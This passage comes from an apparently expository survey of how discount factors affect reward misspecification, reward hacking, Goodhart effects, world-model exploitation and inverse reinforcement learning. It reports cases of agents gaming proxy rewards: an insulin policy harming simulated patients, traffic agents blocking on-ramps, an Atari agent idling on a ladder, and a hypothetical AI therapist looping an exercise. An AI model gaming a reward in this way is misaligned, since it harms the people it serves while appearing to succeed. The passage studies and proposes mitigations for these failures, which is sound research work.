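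Laidlaw and colleagues observed this kind of drift in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy decides how much insulin to give. The specified reward put weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than a sensible base policy would have in the same situation, but over time the small reductions took the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

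### Treating means as ends

One common error is to reward a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to something else, and health is closer to a terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake. An assistant that confuses the two will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

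They show how badly this can go with an MDP of three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

- In the common state the reward is 0. Moving takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability p, and otherwise it remains where it is.
- At the instrumental goal the reward is −1. Moving takes the agent to the terminal goal, and staying keeps it where it is.
- At the terminal goal the reward is a large number M. The agent then always returns to the common state.

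The designers want the highest average reward per step. The best policy is to keep moving. One cycle takes an average of 1/p steps in the common state, plus one step at each goal, and earns M − 1. With M = 20 and p = 1/30, a cycle earns 19 in 32 steps, or 0.59 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the specified reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20 (+1 here) instead of −1. Staying there averages 1 per step under the specified reward. The intended cycle averages only 0.66 (21 per 32 steps), because going on to the terminal goal gives a reward of 20 but also commits the agent to a long wait in the common state. The optimal policy for the specified reward is therefore the worst policy for the true one.

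The theorem covers a whole family of such errors. Marklund and colleagues consider specified rewards that mix the true reward with the value of the state:

specified reward = (1−β) × true reward + β × value

Adding a constant or rescaling makes no difference. "Value" here is the bias from Blackwell's formula, the gain or loss in total reward from starting in that state. β, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how far the two are mixed up. The quantities for M = 20 and p = 1/30 are as follows.

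| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 17.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.4 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward but almost the highest value, because it is one step from the reward of 20. The theorem is that for any β, however small, if M is large enough and p is small enough, every policy that maximises the specified average has a true average of −1. The proof uses p below β/3 and M above 9/β², which is stricter than necessary. For M = 20 and p = 1/30, a β of about 0.09 is enough.

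The theorem applies only to this MDP. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the agent can't often revisit states with high reward but can stay in or keep returning to states with high value and low reward. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI is rewarded for each short success, and a cured patient leaves, its optimal policy may be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever. The boat in CoastRunners could similarly keep collecting reward because its targets kept reappearing. Potential shaping lets designers reward progress without changing the optimal policy, but they must also penalise the agent for moving back away from the goal.

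### How reward learning produces the error

Designers who write a reward by hand often reward the means deliberately, to speed up learning. A learned reward can contain the same error even if nobody intended it.

A common method of reward learning fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. It assumes that the probability of choosing one clip over the other depends only on the difference between their total rewards. But people also care how a clip ends. They will probably prefer a clip that ends with a robot about to reach its goal, even if nothing good has happened in it yet. Marklund and colleagues model a person as judging each clip by its total reward plus the value of its final state.

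Consider clips of a single step that start in the same state. One ends in state x and the other in state y.

- The person's strength of preference is V(x) − V(y), because the reward of the starting state is the same in both clips and cancels.
- The learning method interprets it as R̂(x) − R̂(y), where R̂ is the reward it is fitting.

With unlimited data the two must be equal, so if the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is the case β = 1. In the three-state example with p = 1/30, an agent that maximises the average of this learned reward stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is above 1.04. With longer clips, the method learns some combination of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that this too leads to severe misalignment, but their theorem about learning covers only single-step comparisons.

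The person has already summed the future rewards, and the agent then sums them again. An agent that looked only one step ahead would not double count, so the value of the next state is the right reward for it, as in the construction of R′ at γ* = 0. In the three-state example, an agent given the values in the table as its reward moves on to the terminal goal if γ is below about 0.08 and stays at the instrumental goal if γ is higher.

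Trained agents provide some evidence. Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and others in which agents played Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This fits the theory, but the learned reward was not an exact mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues also think their definition is probably too narrow for real settings.

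### The same example with discounting

The theorems above use average reward, so γ doesn't appear in them. We can see the effect of γ by discounting the example with M = 20, p = 1/30 and a specified reward of +1 at the instrumental goal.

Let k be the average discount accumulated between entering the common state and reaching the instrumental goal. After one step, the agent has either reached the goal, with probability 1/30, or returned to the common state, with probability 29/30, and faces the same wait again. So k = γ × (1/30 + 29/30 × k), which gives k = γ/(30 − 29γ). This is 0.231 at γ = 0.9 and 0.767 at γ = 0.99.

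An agent at the instrumental goal can stay for ever, which is worth 1/(1−γ). If it always moves on instead, it gets 1 now, 20 one step later, and the same value V again after passing through the common state:

V = 1 + 20γ + γ²kV, so V = (1 + 20γ)/(1 − γ²k)

The true values have the same form, with −1 in place of +1.

| γ | Move on, specified | Stay, specified | Move on, true | Stay, true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
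| 0.9 | 23.4 | 10 | 20.9 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 83.9 | 100 | 75.9 | −100 |

At γ = 0.9 the agent moves on, as intended. At γ = 0.99 it stays at the instrumental goal for ever. To find the switch, we set 1/(1−γ) greater than V and multiply out, which gives

581γ² − 1151γ + 570 < 0

The left side equals (581γ − 570)(γ − 1), so staying is better when γ is between 570/581 (about 0.981) and 1. At γ = 570/581, the effective horizon is about 53 steps. An agent with a shorter horizon takes the reward of 20 at the next step because it gives little weight to the wait that follows. An agent with a longer horizon stays because it gives more weight to the reward of 1 per step that it would miss while waiting.

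This result is consistent with the bound of 2ε/(1−γ). Lowering the specified reward by 1 in every state leaves its optimal policies unchanged and makes the error exactly 1 everywhere. The bound is then 20 at γ = 0.9, where the agent loses nothing, and 200 at γ = 0.99, where it loses 176. The bound allows a loss of up to 2 per step, which is small compared with the range of rewards, −1 to 20, but larger than the difference between any two policies' long-run averages. No policy can collect the 20 often, and in the long run every policy averages between −1 and 0.59 per step.

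The agent tolerates less error as γ rises. At γ = 0.9, it still moves on from the instrumental goal if the specified reward there is as high as 2.5. This maximum is 0.83 at γ = 0.99 and falls to 0.65 as γ approaches 1. If p were 1/1,000 instead of 1/30, it would fall to 0.02 as γ approaches 1.

A more patient agent doesn't always do worse with a wrong reward, however. Suppose that, in the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 four steps later, the 1 is a mistake and going left is truly worth nothing. An agent with γ = 0.8 goes left and earns nothing, while one with γ = 0.9 goes right, as intended. Patience helps here because the wrong reward comes early and the real one late, whereas in the three-state example the real reward is one step away and the wrong one accumulates over time. A shorter horizon would correct the agent in the three-state example but make the agent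 here go left, so we need experiments on multi-step reward hacking to tell whether it helps in practice.

### Unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues set the strictest standard for judging in advance whether a specified reward is safe to optimise. They call two rewards unhackable if raising the return under one can never lower it under the other.

In their example, a household robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A specified reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose at random. Any plan with a higher specified return cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so its true return is no lower, even if only the other plan includes the kitchen. If the specified reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher specified return than cleaning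 the other two rooms but a lower true return.

Even the first reward fails if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.9. Its specified return is 0.9 and its true return is 1.9. Cleaning only the attic instead raises the specified return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, among all stationary policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them ranks all policies equal. The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose randomly between two policies at the start and then stick to its choice. If two rewards are unhackable and neither ranks all policies equal, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Under the first reward, any other policy has the same return as some mixture of these two,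 say the one that uses the best policy 60% of the time. Suppose that under the second reward it matches the 40% mixture instead. Then the 50% mixture is worse than this policy under the first reward and better under the second, so the rewards are hackable. If the rewards are unhackable, every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both, which makes the two rankings identical.

The theorem holds even if we consider only policies that are close to optimal for the specified reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

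It also holds in every finite environment and at every fixed γ, since γ affects only the weights in the occupancy measure. But whether a particular pair of rewards agrees can depend on γ. In the two-choice problem, suppose the true reward for going right is 2 and the designer specifies 3. At γ = 0.9, going right is better under both rewards, and they rank all policies identically. At γ = 0.8, going right has a discounted reward of 0.82 under the true reward and 1.23 under the specified one, compared with 1 for going left, so the two rankings are opposite.

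Skalse and colleagues claimed that, with a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. To find the partner, they gradually change the reward into its negative and stop at the first point where two policies tie. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) found in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that the claim holds only if the policies' occupancy measures, seen as points in space, do not all lie on one line. With only two policies they always do. A reward can then only rank the two in one order, in the other, or as equal, and none of these gives a partner of the required kind. The correction is minor and doesn't affect the main theorem.

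The main theorem shows that hacking is possible in principle, which is much weaker than showing that it will happen. Under its definition, a pair of rewards is hackable even if the agent would never find the policies that make it so. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change, although a policy that did so would have a low specified return and a high true one. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment.

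### Errors in a world model

An agent that plans can also be wrong about the effects of its actions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues extend the theory to world models, which are learned approximations of the transition probabilities. They call a model exploitable if some policy has a higher expected return than another under the model but a lower one in reality.

The result resembles the one for rewards. Among all stationary policies, any model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable, unless either the model or reality ranks them all equal. The proof has to be different because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. It uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. If some small change to a policy raises its value under the model and lowers it in reality, the original and changed policies form an exploitable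 pair. If no policy has such a change, the two rankings must be the same.

Restricting the policies to a finite set guarantees less for models than it does for rewards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a case with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so no unexploitable model can rank them differently from reality. They leave open which conditions would guarantee a useful unexploitable model.

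Here γ matters directly. At γ = 0 the agent counts only its immediate reward, so the model makes no difference and there is nothing to exploit. For higher γ, Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask when a model can be wrong about a pair of policies by a margin of more than ε in both directions. With rewards between 0 and 1, this can't happen as long as the effective horizon is at most

½ × [ 1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

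where δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states. With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, this safe horizon is 11 steps. To extend it to 101 steps, the designer needs a model with an error of 0.01%, a hundred times smaller.

Part of that hundredfold increase comes from holding ε fixed while returns grow. If we measure the error in a policy's return as a share of the highest possible return, the worst case is γδ/(1 − γ + γδ). This is the same formula as for the vacuum cleaner and the staircase, and for δ = 1% it again gives 8% at γ = 0.9 and 50% at γ = 0.99. So a higher γ still makes errors in the model worse by this measure, whereas the corresponding bound for errors in the reward is the same percentage for every γ.

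### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Hackability concerns pairs of policies, but training passes through a sequence of them. The true return often rises at first and then falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the pattern geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

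Each policy's occupancy measure is a point in a space with one coordinate for every state-action pair. These points fill a solid with flat faces, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return measures how far its point lies in that direction. After we remove any part of each reward that adds the same amount to every policy's return, the angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree. If the angle is zero, the rewards rank all policies identically.

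Suppose training starts inside the solid and always moves in the direction that raises the specified return fastest. Until it reaches a face, it moves in a straight line along the specified reward, and the true return also rises if the angle between the specified and true rewards is less than 90°. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and slide along that face, and moving in the new direction may lower the true return.

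A walk across a fenced field works the same way. Suppose the specified reward points north and the true reward points 60° west of north. Each metre north adds 1 to the specified return and 0.5 to the true return. When the walker reaches the fence, they have to follow it in whichever direction still leads north.

| Direction along the fence | Specified gain per metre | True gain per metre |
| --- | --- | --- |
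| 20° east of north | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 45° east of north | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| 45° west of north | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule for a designer who doesn't know the true reward but knows that its angle to the specified reward is at most θ. The designer should stop training when the specified gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the specified reward's arrow. For the walker, whose arrow has length 1, θ is 60° and the threshold is 0.87, so the walker should continue in the first case and stop in the other two. Stopping avoids a loss in the second case but gives up a large gain in the third, because the walker can't tell that the true reward lies to the west rather than the east.

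The rule guarantees that the true return never falls during training. If the gain per unit of distance only decreases along the path, as it does for steepest ascent, the stopping point is also the best point on the path for the worst possible true reward within the angle θ. The proof works for any fixed γ, but γ shapes the solid and so affects which faces the path meets.

The three-state example has the same geometry. Marklund and colleagues draw the long-run shares of time that policies can spend in each state as a triangle, whose corners are staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal and following the intended cycle. The agent can't visit the terminal goal often, so the triangle is very flat. The true reward points almost straight up, towards the corner for the intended cycle. The perpendicular to the triangle's long upper edge also points almost straight up, so a small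 tilt of the reward past that perpendicular moves the optimum to the instrumental goal.

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small MDPs of several kinds, including grids, trees and random transitions, with γ set to 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99. For each MDP, they chose a true reward and a series of specified rewards that differed from it more and more. They computed policies by value iteration rather than training agents by trial and error, and varied how strongly each policy favoured actions with high value under the specified reward. The true return rose at first and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 runs.

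The stopping rule prevented every such drop, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The designer also has to supply θ, and the guarantee fails if the real angle is larger. The rule therefore suits cases where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed gain.

In a separate test on MDPs with randomly drawn transitions and rewards, larger drops were weakly associated with higher γ. The fitted line rises from an average drop of 0.3% of the possible range of true return at γ = 0 to 1.0% at γ = 1, and γ accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The angle between the rewards was a much better predictor. Few of these MDPs probably combine a rare prize with an easy stopping place, as the three-state example does. The experiment is therefore evidence about typical small problems and doesn't rule out a strong effect of γ in particular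 ones.

### Correlated proxies

In Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, the specified reward only has to correlate with the true reward under a base policy. The definition does not limit the error or angle between the two rewards, so the specified reward can be very wrong in states that the base policy never visits.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy. Let r be the correlation, and measure each reward's improvement in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

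true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [ specified improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the base policy's. It is zero if the two are the same and grows quickly if the new policy spends much of its time in places the base policy rarely visits. The theorem requires that the new policy visit only places the base policy also visits.

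The formula comes from splitting the specified reward into a part proportional to the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. The second part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a policy can gain at most √χ² times that much from it. Any specified improvement beyond that must come from the first part. With r = 0.8, a specified improvement of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If the policy needs χ² = 4 to achieve the same specified improvement, the bound falls to −0.25, which no longer guarantees that the true reward improves.

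This suggests training the agent on the specified reward minus a penalty for changing its occupancy measure. The usual penalty in language model training compares action probabilities instead. The two penalties are equivalent at γ = 0, the value Laidlaw and colleagues use for a chatbot that gives a single response. At higher γ the penalties can differ greatly, as they do for the insulin policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can give a similar guarantee in general.

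They tested both penalties on trained neural-network agents. In the traffic simulator, agents without a penalty learned to block motorway on-ramps, which kept the average speed high while the cars on the ramp waited. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and insulin rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Insulin | Pandemic policy |
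| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Specified reward, no penalty | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 |
| Penalty on actions (χ²) | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.3 |
| Penalty on occupancy (χ²) | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.2 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

The occupancy penalty did best of the methods that don't train on the true reward, and for insulin it recovered most of the possible improvement. These results use the penalty strength that scored highest on the true reward, out of several that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way, for example from an estimate of r.

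The method also needs a base policy worth staying close to. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address the case where the only available policy is poor. They train an agent on the specified reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with that of the reference policy, learn a correction to add to the reward, and repeat. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high. On benchmarks that include the family of reward-hacking tasks to which the traffic and insulin simulators belong, this matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including learning a reward from scratch. They argue that correcting a few transitions may be enough even when the original reward leads to very poor behaviour. In the three-state example, lowering one reward from 1 to 0.6 is enough to make the agent move on at every γ.

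## Proofs about rewards inferred from people whose discounting is misjudged

Designers who can't write down a good reward can try to infer one from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this by looking for a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. An IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the person's actions follow from her reward. The model includes a value for her discount factor.

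*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three most common models of how people choose actions. Under optimality, the person always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, she takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the optimal action value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Under maximal causal entropy, she maximises her return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. All three models use a constant γ, which the designers have to supply.

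### Potential shaping

Different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may not single one out. Researchers call this partial identifiability. An important cause is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

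[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second. The same happens at every later state, leaving only −Φ(s₀). (In a task that ends, the terminal state must have potential 0.) Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as γ and the environment stay the same. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour and maximal-causal-entropy behaviour each determine the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without affecting its average. Neither change affects the ranking of policies. Optimal behaviour determines the reward less precisely, because two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently.

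Now suppose that the shaping uses γ₁ but the agent discounts with γ₂. The terms no longer cancel completely, and the additions come to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) × [Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

In effect, the agent gets an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) whenever it enters a state s′. Even if γ₁ and γ₂ are almost equal, this term can outweigh the rest of the reward, because there is no limit on the size of Φ.

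### No guarantee for any error in γ

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use an example with three states to illustrate the problem. A person can go straight from the first state to the last or make a detour through the middle one. Suppose going straight is worth 0, and consider two possible rewards for the two steps of the detour.

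| Rewards on the detour | Value at γ = 0.90 | Value at γ = 0.91 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 901, then −1,000 | 1 | −9 |

The second reward is the first one shaped at γ = 0.90, with a potential of 1,000 in the middle state, so someone with γ = 0.90 behaves the same way under both. If the second is her true reward and the algorithm assumes γ = 0.91, it can infer the first, because the first also makes the detour worth 1 at γ = 0.91. But at that γ the two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders. The inferred and true rewards can also disagree at her actual γ. For example, the algorithm could infer a reward of −909 followed by 1,000, which makes the detour worth 1 at γ = 0.91 but −9 at γ = 0.90.

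In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied behavioural models that predict the same behaviour for any two rewards related by potential shaping. They proved that, with such a model, γ must be exactly right to guarantee that the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, unless actions don't affect the next state. They presumed that a nearly correct γ would still give similar policies, but their later work shows that this isn't guaranteed.

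They measure how wrong an inferred reward is with a distance between rewards. They first replace each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by the two harmless changes above. Then they scale both to length 1 and take half the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. If the distance is small, optimising one reward instead of the other can lose only a small share of the possible range of return.

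By the theorem, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed if the assumed γ differs at all from the person's. In Skalse and Abate's formula, the distance is the sine of half the angle between the rewards, so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60°. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly orthogonal, but a right angle would give 0.71. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error, because it is also the distance between any informative reward and one that ranks all policies equal.

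The figure of 0.5 arises because two people can behave identically even though their true rewards are almost opposite when compared at the assumed γ. The algorithm infers the same reward for both, so that reward must be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of the true rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that the distance can be as large as 1 even when the algorithm estimates the person's γ correctly, if the agent then uses the reward with a different γ.

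These are worst-case results, and a single pair of rewards like those in the table is enough to rule out a guarantee. Few people have a reward of 901 followed by −1,000, so designers may be able to exclude such cases in advance. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards that are zero except on one transition, and say that γ then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. That is true if transitions are deterministic, since the quickest route to a positive reward is best at every γ between 0 and 1. It can be false if transitions are random. Suppose a shortcut has a 50% chance of reaching the reward at once and otherwise never reaches it, while a safe route always reaches it after nine steps of delay. The shortcut is better at γ = 0.9 (0.50 against 0.39), and the safe route is better at γ = 0.99 (0.91 against 0.50).

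### A wrong γ in a new environment

The wrong γ may go unnoticed at first. Under Boltzmann rationality, an agent that stays in the same environment and plans with the same wrong γ will prefer the actions the person took most often, because the algorithm chose the reward to fit them. But designers who only want the agent to act like the person could copy the person's behaviour directly. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that designers infer a reward because the agent may have to act in a different environment.

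Suppose a woman can do a chore that takes an unknown amount of effort, c, and brings a benefit of 100 ten days later. She does it half the time. Under Boltzmann rationality, doing it and skipping it must then have the same value, so c = 100γ¹⁰. Her household assistant uses this equation to infer c, and later must decide whether she should do the same chore for a benefit of 60 that arrives the same day.

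| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred cost of the chore | 34.9 | 90.4 |
| Value of doing it for 60 on the same day | 25.1 | −30.4 |

If her γ is 0.9 but the assistant assumes 0.99, it mistakes her impatience for a strong dislike of the chore. It then turns down the new offer, leaving her 25.1 worse off each time. If it makes the opposite mistake, it accepts an offer that leaves her 30.4 worse off. The assistant can't correct either mistake by planning with a different γ, because the new benefit involves no delay.

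A small error in γ does little harm here. If the assistant assumes 0.91 instead of 0.9, it infers a cost of 38.9 instead of 34.9, so a wrong decision about a same-day offer loses at most 4. The reward has only one unknown number, and the woman's behaviour determines it.

Hong and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They assume that the data single out one set of reward parameters and that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in those parameters. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises can't become more likely again as it rises further. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most proportional to the divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour. For a misjudged γ, that divergence is at most

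2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference between the two effective horizons

They write the last factor in terms of the two discount factors, which is equivalent. Mistaking a discount factor of 0.90 for 0.91 changes the horizon by 1.1 steps, while mistaking 0.990 for 0.991 changes it by 11. The bound is therefore much weaker for patient people.

They tested this on three small grids where a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint for a reward of 1 or continue past lava to a goal with a larger, unknown reward. The person's γ was lower than the algorithm assumed. The error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence in behaviour. The result was similar in a lunar landing game that used a model of human play based on demonstrations from ten people, although the players' bias seemed to be about gravity rather than time.

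Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely determine a unique reward in practice, and that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a unique reward is strong. The two sets of proofs are consistent because this assumption excludes the potential shaping that the negative results depend on. The positive result is more relevant to a designer who needs to estimate a few numbers, such as how much a person dislikes a chore. If the reward can take any value on every transition, the negative results apply, unless the algorithm's bias toward simple rewards happens to exclude the extreme ones.

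### People who discount hyperbolically

People often discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward by 1/(1 + κ × delay), and may abandon their plans as a result. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and enjoying the benefits a step after that gives 30. Going home is worth 0. With κ = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

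Her behavior depends on how she deals with this conflict. A resolute person buys the membership and exercises as planned. A naïve person buys it expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy it. With a constant γ, all three would behave optimally.

An IRL algorithm must therefore assume something about the person's type as well as her discounting. If it assumes optimal behaviour with a constant γ, it can't attribute the naïve person's behaviour to someone who wanted to exercise. She bought a membership and went straight home, so if going home is worth 0, the algorithm must infer that buying memberships isn't unpleasant for her.

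Skalse and Abate prove that even when the type and κ are known, noisy versions of all three types leave the reward too ambiguous to determine the optimal policy for a constant γ. This holds in almost any environment where episodes have a limited length, unless γ equals the person's discount over the first step, 1/(1+κ). Even with that γ, the ambiguity remains in some environments. This is a problem for designers who want to help people carry out consistent plans, because standard planning methods need a constant γ.

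### When the simpler model works better

For some purposes, a constant γ can be the better choice even if people discount hyperbolically. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI that encourages people to pursue a distant goal, as a health app might encourage someone to do physiotherapy instead of watching television. Its interventions temporarily make a person more patient. The AI gains 1 if the person reaches the goal, loses 1 if she ends up at the distraction, and loses 0.1 for each intervention.

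Moore and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states and ran each one five times. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, with κ between 0.1 and 5. The goal was worth 1 to them and the distraction between 0.1 and 0.5, and every step towards either gave a small negative reward. In most versions, the AI had to learn the transition probabilities as it went along.

Moore and colleagues recommend modelling each person with γ = 1/(1+κ), which matches hyperbolic discounting over the first step and then falls faster. With κ = 1, a reward three steps away has a weight of 0.125 in the model and 0.25 for the person. The AI therefore underestimates how much she cares about distant goals and expects her to give up more often than she does. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions such as deterministic transitions and no cost per step, the AI never misses an intervention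 that she needs. An older approximation, γ = e^(−κ), also never misses one, but it is always lower and causes more unnecessary interventions.

When the AI had to learn the transitions, it got more reward with this constant γ than with a hyperbolic model that used the correct κ. The hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately, but its few mistakes more often led the AI to withhold a necessary intervention. When the AI knew the transitions, it did as well with the hyperbolic model as an AI that knew everything about the person. Always intervening did badly, with a false-positive rate of 0.8, compared with 0.075 for γ = e^(−κ) and a lower rate for γ = 1/(1+κ). Setting γ 0.2 above the recommended value led to more missed interventions and less reward.

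The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discounting. The versions with a fixed γ also assumed that interventions were as effective as possible, while the hyperbolic version used their true effect. This probably made the fixed-γ versions quicker to intervene, which helped because the penalty for an intervention was small compared with the loss from a missed goal. All the people were simulated, and the AI knew κ.

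The study also doesn't test reward inference, where underestimating patience in the same way could cause a lot of harm. Suppose the woman with the chore has κ = 1. A benefit of 100 in ten days is then worth 100/11 = 9.1 to her today, so if she does the chore half the time, the chore itself must have a reward of −9.1 for her. An assistant that models her with γ = 0.5 would infer a reward of −0.1 and might give her the chore in return for almost no benefit.

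### Preferences that reveal advantage

So far the data have been people's own actions, but rewards can also be learned from people's comparisons of clips. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) consider what happens if people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were. Earlier work by Knox and others had found that this assumption fits human preferences better.

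The measure of a decision's quality is its optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. For the vacuum cleaner with a full battery at γ = 0.9, quiet mode has an advantage of 0 and turbo −0.71. If people compare clips by their total advantage, the standard method learns A* and treats it as a reward.

Mistaking exact optimal advantages for rewards doesn't change the optimal policy. The best available reward in every state is 0, so the optimal value of every state is also 0. The Bellman equation then gives each action a value of A*(s, a) + γ × 0, so γ doesn't affect which action is best. The learned reward is the original reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*, averaged over the possible next states. Subtracting V*(s) also prevents the double counting that occurs when an agent treats value as reward, because the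 agent gains nothing by staying in a valuable state.

Interpreting the learned function as the advantage would resolve a puzzle about single-step clips. These clips contain no delay, so the learned function is the same whatever γ the designers have in mind. If it were an ordinary reward, the later choice of γ could change the optimal policy, and the preferences would give no guidance on which γ to choose. Any γ works if the function is the advantage, including 0, so the agent can take the action with the highest learned advantage.

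Errors in the learned advantage make γ matter again. Adding the same constant to every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the data can't determine that constant. If it is 0.1, an agent has a reason to keep a task going forever, because the discounted total of the extra reward is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0, only the current step's 0.1 counts. A negative constant gives the agent a reason to finish early.

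Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small gridworlds without discounting. They compared agents that maximised the sum of the learned advantages with agents that took the action with the highest advantage in each state. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, it differed in the direction they had predicted from whether an agent could follow a loop whose learned advantages had a positive total. Adding clips that continue after the end of an episode, with zero reward, reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

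A low γ is therefore safer for an agent that treats learned advantages as rewards. The advantages already reflect the long-term effects that people considered, but they also reflect how those people discounted them. If the people judging the vacuum cleaner had γ = 0.5, turbo would have an advantage of 0 and quiet mode −0.14, and the robot would use turbo whatever γ its designers chose.

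## Formal models of shutdown, power and influence over people

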